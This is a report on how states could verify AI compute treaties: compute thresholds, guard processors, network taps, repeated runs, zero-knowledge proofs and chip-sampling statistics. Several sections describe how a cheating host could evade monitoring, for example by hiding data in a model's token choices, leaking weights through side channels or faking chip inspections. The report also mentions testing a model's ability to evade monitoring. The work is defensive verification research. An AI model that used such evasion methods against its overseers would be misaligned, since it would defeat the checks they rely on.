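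Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models' capabilities with the computation used to train them, and estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training computation each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, gives a much higher range. It tracks the most efficient model to reach each level of capability, including models that reached it well after the leaders. This measure is useful for a treaty because a state may be content to copy last year's best model with less computation.

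| Estimated gain per year | Basis | Time for the required computation to halve | Time for it to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Initial training only, 2012–2023, quoted by MIRI | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 2 months | 7 months |

The widely used limit of 10^26 training operations is already out of date. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty that applied only above 10^26 would not have covered these models.

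*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves open whether Anthropic's strongest models used more. The disclosure is clear evidence against a limit of 10^26, but weaker evidence against monitoring computation at all, because the parties could choose a lower limit.

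Anthropic has already proposed a lower training-compute threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had treated 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead. About 1,200 H100s, or roughly 150 standard servers, could complete a run of that size in 100 days at peak speed, so an inspector would have to look for much smaller sites than under the 10^26 threshold.

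McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A similar difference between two states would be awkward for a treaty, because the same limit would let the more efficient state build the better model. Since training methods are secret, neither side could be sure which state that was.

McCandlish thinks the rate could also rise as AI does more of the research into better methods. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research group METR examined how far AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work. Much of the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Officials setting a treaty's next limit would want this kind of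 evidence, and companies would have the same reason to withhold it.

Limits on warheads had no close equivalent to this problem. The Trilateral Initiative's threshold of 2 kilograms of plutonium means much the same now as it did in the 1990s, because the physics has not changed. The nearest precedent is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which froze the number of missile launchers but let each side put several warheads on each missile, so the same launchers came to carry far more weapons. Later treaties counted warheads as well. Each side could watch the other's missile tests for signs of multiple warheads, but a better training method may have no signs visible from outside.

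### Freezing the security component

One way to avoid repeated approvals is to put the parts that matter most into a small security component that stays the same in each new generation of accelerators. The parties would examine this component once, in great detail.

Freezing the component works best if it is a separate chip. A block inside the accelerator would need a new physical layout whenever the manufacturer changed its production process, and the inspector would have to check each new layout. A separate chip could keep using an old process with features large enough to examine, much like the processor in Kütt and Glaser's Apple II. Its connections to the accelerator would still change. Freezing it would also do more to preserve an approval of the accelerator's identity than of its activity records, which depend on the accelerator itself.

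Leaving a component unchanged also leaves its flaws in place. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that security chips made by Infineon, a German company, had been generating weak encryption keys since at least 2012. Many laptops and identity cards contained the chips, and some affected products had passed demanding official certification. A similar flaw in a treaty component could affect every generation of accelerator at once. The parties would need an agreed way to replace the component, and would then have to approve the replacement.

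### Moving the limit

A limit on operations can have a review date. Daley argues that work on AI verification needs short cycles that allow revision, because it cannot take the two decades that scientists spent developing methods for the nuclear test ban. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year and the limit is reviewed every 12 months, then by each review the limit would allow training that had needed six times as many operations a year earlier. Reviewing it about every four and a half months would keep that factor below two.

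States have rarely updated treaties that quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of controlled chemicals, but its members first changed those lists in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect. That change added the Novichok nerve agents and came into force 27 months after one of them was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 56 in 27 months. Every review would also give opponents of an AI treaty another chance to demand conditions the other side could not accept.

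The parties could instead agree that the limit falls automatically unless they decide otherwise. This would remove the delay, but a limit that kept pace with a fixed level of capability would eventually become too low to enforce. A limit of 10^26 operations that fell sixfold a year would be about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. At peak speed, 54 H100s in seven servers could complete a run of that size in 100 days, and no inspection system could plausibly find every such group of chips in a large country. The limit might take longer to fall that far, since Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later.

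How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If states only want warning of each other's largest training runs, as in Daley's example, they could leave the limit unchanged for longer, because the largest runs would still use an exceptional amount of computing power. But Kaplan's disclosure suggests the states would miss some important models. Daley also points out that a model can gain new abilities from extra computation while answering questions, without a new training run.

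Another option is to limit something closer to capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, in which developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of his evidence. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The comparison is imperfect because the companies measure loss on different data.

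Anthropic prefers to combine several tests, including tests of the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, with independent evaluators inside the companies. Such a standard should stay meaningful for longer than a limit on the number of operations, which would soon be out of date. But it is much harder to verify between rivals, because the test results are secret. Negotiators would have to decide whether a longer-lasting standard is worth the far greater access it requires.

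### Adding equipment to chips already in use

Cankaya's proposal avoids some of these delays because inspectors would attach separate equipment to the cables of existing data centres, without changing the accelerators. Nobody would have to wait for a new generation of chips or examine each one. He wants the equipment to use parts that manufacturers already make and to be deployable in weeks or months. He expects that it must cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent, to be politically and commercially acceptable.

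Weeks or months is a design requirement, and no one has yet shown that a complete system can meet it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan also needs purpose-built hardware in data centres. It deliberately assumes that training methods will improve rapidly and that developers can spread large runs across many small sites, so their estimate does not depend on a limit staying at 10^26. The two timescales are compatible if development and testing take years and installation takes months.

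Once installed, this equipment would be easier to adapt to new rules than a counter of operations. Cankaya wants it to capture enough detail about each piece of work that the parties could later check for different things by changing the software. If they lowered a limit or banned a new training method, they could keep the hardware, but they would have to approve the new software. The host would want to be sure that the new version did not release more information than the old one.

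The hardware would need replacing eventually too. Nvidia doubled the speed of the links between its accelerators with Blackwell and doubled it again with Rubin, so a device that could record all the traffic on an H100's links would miss most of the traffic on Rubin's. Designers can keep external equipment simple and need to change it only when the connections change. But they would still have to finish and approve each faster version before the new accelerators arrived, or accept a period in which the newest and most powerful chips ran unmonitored.

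## Designs that need no chip trusted by both states

Nobody can prove that a modern accelerator is free of hidden functions, so several researchers have looked for checks that would work even if it had them. One proposal puts a small secure processor beside each accelerator. Another records a data centre's network traffic and lets each state re-run samples of the work on machines it trusts. A third moves the analysis to a data centre that both states have verified. All three use ideas from warhead inspections and still require some trust.

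### A guard processor beside the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG, which seals an accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can also read some of the accelerator's internal state. The guarantee processor signs the data it sends out and encrypts it so that only the intended recipient, such as the owner or a regulator, can read it. It can also run a program that makes the accelerator follow agreed rules.

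A flexHEG is essentially an information barrier that stays with the chip for its whole working life. Ideally its processor would have an open design, like the UK–Norway barrier, so that both sides could study it. The main difference is that the parties could load new checks onto a flexHEG as their rules changed. Designers of warhead verification equipment have mostly tried to remove that ability, because an attacker could use it to load a malicious program.

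*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, considers several versions. Manufacturers could build the hardware into new accelerators, data centres could add it to existing ones, or engineers could change only the firmware or software. One option adapts the network interface controller, which connects a server to its network, because the data already pass through it.

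With a flexHEG, the two states don't have to trust the accelerator, but they both have to trust the guarantee processor. That is a smaller problem, though probably still a hard one, because a processor fast enough to examine an accelerator's traffic would be far more complex than the chip in an Apple II. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an April 2026 paper by Cankaya and others, cites a survey of ways to verify how a chip was designed and made. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya also doubts that anyone will soon build an enclosure for a flexHEG that a state could not open undetected, so flexHEGs might need guards as well.

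Confidential computing, which many commercial accelerators already offer, is a weaker version of the same idea. It helps customers who distrust a cloud company, but a state is a much stronger opponent and could take some of the chips apart in its own laboratories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of such built-in features and warns that states might have to replace insecure chips.

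### One request through Cankaya's design

Cankaya's design, which he published as a working draft in June 2026, starts with a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators that can communicate with the outside world only through monitored links. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot running on this group to summarise a contract.

The request arrives over one of those links and passes through a network tap that the inspector supplied. The tap cannot identify it as a request within the stream of data packets, which also contains other customers' requests, file transfers and maintenance commands. The tap hashes each batch of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The summary goes back to the customer through the same tap, a word or part of a word at a time, and the tap hashes that too.

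The host has good reason to worry about a foreign tap that reads its customers' contracts, so a glass splitter on the outgoing optical fibre gives it an exact copy of everything the tap sends. The host recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic and would notice any extra data. A malicious tap could still signal through the timing or wavelength of its light, so the hashes then pass through a device that the host controls. This device converts the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, which it sends on its own schedule. The host could use this device to alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's equipment for comparison.

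This arrangement largely avoids the deadlock that Tolk described. Both parties see everything that leaves the equipment, so it matters much less who was last alone with it.

The host stores the contract, the summary and the rest of the traffic, or what it would need to reproduce them exactly. It also writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job. Most requests involve no further steps.

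Suppose a model summarises a contract, and a month later the inspector picks that request's hashes at random. Her choice travels over a one-way link to an evaluation room inside the host's data centre. The room, which might hold only three racks of servers, contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party, with hardware and software from different sources. The host gives each system the stored data. Each system checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the contract and the summary, and runs the model again to see if the summary matches. Screening software then checks whether the work was allowed, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.

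The systems compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. The result passes through the same kind of splitters and re-timing device as the hashes. If the systems find no problem, the message only needs to repeat the hashes the inspector asked about. She learns that the host accounted for that piece of traffic, but not that it contained a contract.

If the host cannot produce data that match the hashes, it fails the check. If the model produces a different summary, the parties have to investigate whether the host lied or a machine malfunctioned. If the three systems disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate the disagreement. A guilty host might program its own system to disagree, which would turn proof of a violation into a technical dispute.

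Rerunning a large model takes powerful accelerators, so the problem of chips that neither side can fully examine returns. Cankaya proposes pairing the accelerators with a small, simple computer that each side trusts for itself. This computer gives an accelerator the inputs but withholds the result that the host claimed, then compares the two results itself. A tampered accelerator therefore lacks the information it needs to fake a match. The protection is incomplete, because the host supplies the inputs and might hide the desired answer in them. The inspector would still be wise to buy her accelerators where the host cannot tamper with them.

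### Simple glass in a complicated building

Both sides have to inspect only the parts that control where data can go:

- Splitters copy the light in a fibre. The simplest kind consists of glass strands fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.
- One-way links let data travel in a single direction. The sending end has a laser and no detector, the receiving end has a detector and no laser, and the host can watch for light going the wrong way.
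- Enclosures and filters stop signals from leaving by any route other than the monitored cables.

Parts such as splitters contain no software and store no data. They are even simpler than the 500-component analogue board for warhead verification. If inspecting a splitter under a microscope is not enough, the parties can replace it and send the original to a laboratory. The processors connected to these parts can be as complicated as necessary, provided each side trusts its own. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* also suggests keeping the taps minimal by leaving all the analysis to separate machines.

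These designs achieve the simplicity that warhead researchers wanted, but in the equipment around the chips. That equipment must not let any data pass unmonitored. A warhead barrier is a single instrument next to a single container, but a site with 100,000 accelerators in groups of 300 would have more than 300 monitored groups, and one concealed cable could bypass the taps of any of them. Cankaya therefore wants cameras, controls on who enters and what they touch, random hardware inspections, and sensors for suspicious radio signals or sound. He has not yet worked out how the parties would install the taps securely or power them.

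Power cables and radio emissions can also carry data. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that enclosures, sensors, jammers and inspections could limit leaks to a few kilobits a second, with parts costing less than 1 per cent as much as the monitored cluster. The estimate came from a three-week study, so it is very preliminary. At 5 kilobits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years to leak, but a short message, such as the answer to a military planning question, would take less than a second.

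The evaluation room needs much tighter protection because machines built by the inspector's side handle the host's models and customer data there. Cankaya thinks that leaking even a few bits to the inspector could matter, but the room is small enough to guard far more heavily than a whole data centre.

### Messages hidden in ordinary answers

A cheating host could also send secrets through the monitored cables by hiding them in legitimate traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* deals with the simpler methods by adding an "active warden", a device that receives each packet, overwrites the fields that could hide a message, and sends the packet on at a fixed time. Some of these fields have to contain unpredictable numbers, or hackers could hijack the connection. Whoever chose the numbers could encode a message in them, so the host and the inspector choose them together. Each commits to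 a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers, and the warden combines them so that neither side can control the result.

The host could leak far more data through the model's answers than by faking hardware failures. Chips round off their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Repeating a run may give slightly different results, so a check that works this way has to tolerate small differences. The host can exploit that tolerance to hide data by occasionally choosing one plausible word over another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that this would hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. If the host controlled every answer at full capacity, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out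 a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures at a believable rate would leak only about a kilobit a day.

Making the repeated run match the original exactly would leave no tolerance to exploit. Cankaya says this requires the host to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. In April 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released software that makes large models give exactly repeatable results, reportedly with little loss of speed. The host would still have to preserve this repeatability through every software update. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes a less demanding approach. It measures how well permitted work predicts each output and treats the unpredictable remainder as the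 most that the host could have hidden.

Another limit of taps at the edge of a cluster is that they only make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out, and do not stop the work itself. Cankaya suggests adding timed memory tests. The inspector's equipment could fill a machine's memory with random data and then request random pieces of it. Correct, prompt replies would show that no space was left for a hidden model. A machine can read its own memory in about a ten-millionth of a second, but fetching data from another machine takes one or two millionths, so a late reply would suggest that the data were elsewhere. Filling the fast memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, during which the accelerators could do no other work.

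Training a model is harder to monitor than using it to answer questions. A training run may need thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, so either the monitored boundary would have to surround the whole cluster or the taps would have to handle the much heavier traffic between its parts.

### Analysis on neutral ground

Harack and colleagues also propose putting narrow-purpose verification hardware in each state's data centres, but they would run the confidential analysis at a separate data centre that both states had verified. The closest warhead precedent is the double-locked store for templates, which neither side could open alone.

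A shared centre needs only one set of guards and inspections, whereas Cankaya's design could require an evaluation room in every large data centre, and secrets might leak from each room. But the host would have to send its data to the shared centre, and Cankaya prefers that confidential data never leave the host's building, even encrypted. The centre would also be an exceptionally valuable target for spies because it would hold samples from rival states' models. Harack and colleagues want their plan to work even if armed forces and intelligence agencies use the monitored chips, but these users are the least likely to let data leave the country.

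To verify the centre, the states would also have to decide which processors to put in it. If both had to trust the same processors, they would again have to examine chips, though far fewer, and they could choose them for the purpose. They could avoid this by giving each side its own machines, as in Cankaya's evaluation room. The two proposals would then differ mainly in where the room was.

Harack and colleagues argue that verification may be easier for digital activity than people assume, because cryptography already lets strangers around the world check each other's identities and messages on the internet. Internet users rely on their own devices for this checking, so the comparison better supports designs in which each state checks the evidence on its own computer than designs in which both rely on one machine.

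### Why repetition favours chips

Cryptographers often gain confidence by asking the same kind of question many times. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review of the proposal behind the bubble-detector experiment, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues illustrate this with a number puzzle. The host claims to know the two prime factors of a very large number N. Anyone who knows them can easily find square roots in arithmetic modulo N, which keeps only the remainder after division by N. Without the factors, finding these roots is practically impossible.

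1. The inspector picks a number b and sends its square, s = b² modulo N.
2. The host picks a random number r and sends back two numbers, r² and s × r², both modulo N.
3. The inspector chooses one of the two and asks for its square root.
4. The host replies with r or with r × √s, and the inspector squares the reply to check it.

A host that does not know √s could prepare for either question but not for both, so each round has a 50 per cent chance of exposing it. After 20 rounds, its chance of escaping detection is about one in a million. The inspector never sees both r and r × √s, so she cannot work out √s from the answers. Any modern computer can finish the exchange in seconds.

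Marleau and colleagues found that the analogy with warheads soon fails. A radiation measurement could take anywhere from tens of minutes to hours, so 20 one-hour rounds would take most of a day for one object. They thought that much more than tens of measurements per object would be impractical. Repetition also makes a genuine warhead more likely to fail a test by chance and expose part of the secret mask. A slight misalignment that is invisible in one measurement may reveal the warhead's edges after many.

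The warhead test also needs a trusted reference warhead at every inspection. A computation needs no separate reference, because the model and the input determine the correct output if the run is exactly repeatable. Repeating the run uses a little electricity and accelerator time, reveals nothing new to the inspector and wears nothing out.

The warhead proposal let the inspector choose the object and the mask at the last minute, an element the Sandia group thought valuable with any detector. Cankaya's design depends on the same principle. The host commits to every batch of traffic before the inspector chooses which to examine, so it cannot prepare honest records for only those batches.

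### What a zero-knowledge proof costs

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the evaluation room. The host would run its model, produce a mathematical proof that the committed model and input gave the committed output, and send only the proof. The inspector would check the proof on her own computer, and none of her equipment would handle the host's secrets. Cankaya treats this as a second option, to adopt if the technology matures.

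The obvious obstacle is how long the proofs take. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. An ordinary pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 5.3 × 10^13 operations, which an A100 could complete in 0.17 seconds at peak speed. The proof therefore took several thousand times as long as the pass itself would at that speed.

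Proving every request would be impractical at that rate, but the inspector needs only a sample. Cankaya calculates that 100 accelerators in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 such requests a day. Extrapolating from much smaller models, he expects a model 100 times larger to take only ten times as long per proof. If the time instead grew in proportion to the model's size, one proof would take about 22 hours. A survey he cites suggests that faster hardware could cut proving times by a factor of 10 to 100, although zkLLM already gets part of that speedup by running on a graphics processor.

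These systems have limits besides speed. They calculate with whole numbers, while accelerators use rounded decimals. Using whole numbers barely affects the quality of a model's answers, but it can change the exact output, and the inspector needs an exact match. Nobody has yet shown that a proof can efficiently reproduce an accelerator's rounding. Most systems also require the host to reveal the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret. Even a perfect proof would establish only that the declared work was correct, so the inspector would still need taps and physical security to check that the same chips did nothing else.

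### What engineers have built

Many of the parts exist. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to tap and timestamp its network traffic. In 2020, researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a commercial network switch that could handle links of 100 gigabits a second, but it served a single owner who trusted the switch. Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces an accelerator's results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

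The complete gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* has run only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. According to Cankaya, a treaty would probably need an active warden built directly into a simple programmable circuit, but nobody has built one yet, and engineers are still investigating whether glass splitters work reliably on the fastest links.

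Two companies are working on larger pilots. Amodo, a hardware firm, plans to combine taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, reports that Amodo lists 17 pieces of engineering this approach needs and rates only four as active.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each. The system will initially combine confidential computing with power measurements, location checks and network monitoring, and Lucid plans to add repeated computation. A government-funded institute will try to defeat the system, using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and will publish the failures. This is the nearest AI equivalent of Field Test 34,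 in which the organisers cheated on purpose. Lucid calls the project "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Cost | Time to deploy | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | A processor and enclosure for each accelerator or small group | Years if built into new chips, possibly less for retrofits | One processor design, every copy of it, and the enclosure |
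| Cankaya's taps and repeated runs | Target of less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware | Target of weeks or months, after development | The optical parts, the physical security of the site, and each side's own computers |
| Neutral data centre | Recording hardware in every data centre, plus a shared site | A few years of serious effort | The shared site, its staff and the transfer of data to it |

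Cankaya's figures are design targets, so the table probably makes his approach look better than it would be in practice. His approach does have an advantage over flexHEGs, because states already know how to inspect glass and guard a building but don't yet know how to prove that a processor is uncompromised.

States would not have to rely on any one route. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to provide separate evidence of compliance:

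- security features built into accelerators;
- network taps, with analysis of the data they capture;
- sensors for power use and similar signals, to check that declared work accounts for all of a data centre's activity;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

They place flexHEGs among the network taps and note that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Cankaya's design belongs in the same layer. The neutral data centre is more of a shared facility for analysing what the taps and sensors collect, so the technical layers are less independent than they appear. A flaw in that facility could undermine the evidence from both the taps and the sensors.

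Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers depend on people and could start much sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its accomplices carefully. They could also expose a secret data centre, since an engineer may know about one that has no taps or other monitoring equipment.

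## Choosing how many chips to examine

Whichever of these designs the parties choose, someone has to check that the host has not tampered with the equipment or the chips it covers. Inspectors can do this without examining every chip, which answers the common objection that they could plan to examine every warhead in an arsenal but could never examine 20 million accelerators. If inspectors choose chips at random, the share they have to examine depends on how many chips the host must alter to gain anything, and for most serious violations that number is large.

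### How large a random sample has to be

Suppose a host has N chips and has altered M of them, for example by disabling their activity logs. An inspector draws n chips at random and examines each one. Assume for now that her examination never misses an altered chip.

1. The chance that a single draw gives an unaltered chip is 1 − M/N.
2. The chance that all n draws give unaltered chips is (1 − M/N)^n.
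3. If she wants a probability p of finding at least one altered chip, the figure in step 2 must be no more than 1 − p.
4. Taking logarithms gives the sample size, n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N).

When M is a small part of N, ln(1 − M/N) is very close to −M/N. For a 90 per cent chance of success, ln(1 − p) is about −2.3, so n is about 2.3 × N/M. The sample is therefore a fraction of about 2.3/M of all the chips, whatever N is. A 99 per cent chance takes twice as many draws.

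The formula assumes that the inspector may draw the same object twice. Avoiding repeats noticeably reduces the number of draws only when she examines a large part of the stock, as the warhead column shows.

| | Warheads | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total (N) | 1,000 | 10 million |
| False or altered (M) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Draws for a 90 per cent chance | 230, or 205 without repeats | About 2,300 |
| Share of the total | 21 to 23 per cent | 0.023 per cent |

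The chip inspector examines about ten times as many objects as the warhead inspector but a far smaller share of them. She can examine a smaller share because a violation would have to involve many chips to matter much. A single H100 running at peak speed would take about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Even one false warhead could matter, though, and an inspector would have to examine 900 of 1,000 warheads to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

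### Two estimates from 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI chips. In its scheme, each chip logs a hash of the model weights held in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. The inspector confirms a chip's serial number, reads its log and looks for physical tampering. Over 30 days, a chip has a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one hash, so Shavit's formula is the one above with M reduced by 5 per cent. To catch a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations among 10 million chips as fast as the H100, an inspector would need to examine about 6,000 chips a year.

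For a smaller run of 10^25 operations, and chips three times as fast, the number of chips to check was 232,000 a year. Shavit guessed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Baker used a slightly simpler formula in the same year and assumed a much larger stock of 2.5 billion chips, far above production at the time. A serious violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips annually if the violation used 10,000 chips, or 58,000 if it used 100,000.

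Baker compared this with the IAEA's workload. The agency checked 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020, and Baker estimated that its inspectors also examine about 140,000 items a year, assuming 250 items at each of 560 facilities. The upper chip figure is about four times that. Baker thought the comparison acceptable because a world with 2.5 billion AI chips would also have a larger economy to pay for inspections.

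To estimate lost production, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 out of use for a day. Even if AI chips produced all of the world's output, the interruptions would reduce it by 0.006 per cent, compared with about 0.002 per cent for nuclear inspections. Baker called these figures extremely rough, but they are still useful for showing that the number of chips in the world is not, by itself, an obstacle.

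### The same calculation with current chips

Baker assumed a stock of chips more than 100 times larger than today's total, which is nearer 20 million. But the smallest violation Baker considered was also large, since 10,000 H100s running for a year could complete about 3 × 10^26 operations. Current proposals would cover runs 30 times smaller.

Chips also differ in speed, so the host can reduce M by using faster ones. By Epoch AI's measure, a B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. A host could therefore complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days with about 4,600 B300s instead of 11,700 H100s. If every chip had an equal chance of selection, the inspector would need about 10,000 draws to catch the B300s. She can avoid this by making a chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed. She then needs about 3,900 draws whether the host uses B300s or H100s.

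The table uses this method and a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. It assumes that each training run lasts 100 days at peak speed and that the inspector completes one round of sampling in that time. The first row represents the smallest of the five leading laboratories in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

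| What the altered chips do | H100 equivalents altered | Draws per round | Draws per year | Inspectors, at Shavit's 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the work of a laboratory the size of SpaceXAI in 2025 | 615,000 | 74 | 270 | 1 |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 11,700 | 3,900 | 14,400 | 14 |
| A run of 10^25 operations | 1,170 | 39,000 | 144,000 | 144 |
| A run of 4.6 × 10^23 operations | 54 | 850,000 | 3.1 million | 3,100 |

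At a limit of 10^26, the work looks easy compared with the IAEA's. At 10^25, it is about as much work as Baker estimates the IAEA already does. The last row shows the limit the parties would reach if they started at 10^26 and divided it by six each year for three years. That limit would require about 11 times as many inspectors as the IAEA had.

Training runs at well below the chips' peak speed, so the host would need two or three times as many chips and the inspector could sample correspondingly fewer. She would need a larger sample as the total number of chips grows. If the world's computing power triples in a year while the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold, the sample for that capability grows 18-fold. Shavit expected some such growth, but thought that runs near the frontier would remain easy to catch because they would keep using a large share of the world's chips.

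A host would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because halving the number of chips doubles the length of the run and gives the inspector twice as many rounds in which to find one. Shavit calculated that this would improve the host's chance of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent. It would, however, delay the inspector's warning.

### What each examination costs

Taking a few thousand chips out of service would not disrupt the industry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, the world's data centres would replace about 90,000 of 20 million chips each year, six times the sample needed for a limit of 10^26.

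Those replacements also give a dishonest host an excuse, since it could say the chip the inspector wants broke last month and was scrapped. Inspectors would probably have to require hosts to keep broken chips for inspection. Baker proposes a similar rule for chips in transit. Data centres would keep each chip for a minimum time after it arrived, so that they could not repeatedly claim to have just shipped the one under inspection.

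The cost depends mostly on what the inspector does to each chip. Reading a serial number takes moments. Laboratory analysis might destroy every chip she examines. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, so replacing the chips alone would cost $360 million a year for a limit of 10^26 and $3.6 billion for 10^25. Even the larger sum is under half a per cent of the nearly $1 trillion that Epoch AI expects the industry to invest in 2026. But a full analysis of 336 billion transistors would take far more work per chip than the table assumes with its figure of 1,000 chips per inspector.

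Travel also matters, but the formula assumes independent draws, so an inspector who saves time by examining whole racks may overestimate her chance of finding an altered chip. Suppose she visits 32 racks of 72 accelerators and examines every chip, for a total of 2,304. If the host has altered 10,000 of its 10 million chips and spread them at random, she has a 90 per cent chance of finding one. A host that trains on whole racks would more likely concentrate them in about 139 of its 139,000 racks, which reduces her chance to about 3 per cent. To restore it to 90 per cent, she would have to visit about 2,300 racks, though she would need to examine only one chip in each.

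The inspector could avoid some travel by having the chips sent to her. Shavit suggests sending them to a neutral inspection site, which might also suit hosts that do not want foreign inspectors in their data centres. The host would remove storage devices and other sensitive parts before sending the chips.

### When examining more chips does not help

The calculation so far assumes a perfect examination. If the inspector notices an altered chip only with probability q, she has to replace M with qM in the formula. With 10,000 altered chips among 10 million, the sample grows like this:

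| Chance of noticing an altered chip (q) | Draws for a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 2,300 |
| 50 per cent | 4,600 |
| 1 per cent | 230,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

A test that works half the time is therefore tolerable if it fails at random. But if it always detects one kind of alteration and never detects another, a host that knows this will choose the second kind, and q will be zero. Current tests of modern chips give hosts many opportunities to do this.

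Cheats have already found simpler ways to bring q close to zero. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the conspirators showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already left the country. The copies carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Checking ten times as many stickers would not have exposed the copies, because the stickers were convincing. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and, for stronger confirmation, verifying a running chip's identity cryptographically. Against a state, the cryptographic check is reliable only if the chip's secret key is well protected.

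If a manufacturer has built a hidden switch into the design shared by every chip, M equals N and the first chip drawn is certain to be flawed. Examining that one chip is enough if the inspector's examination can reveal the switch. Otherwise, examining all 10 million would not help.

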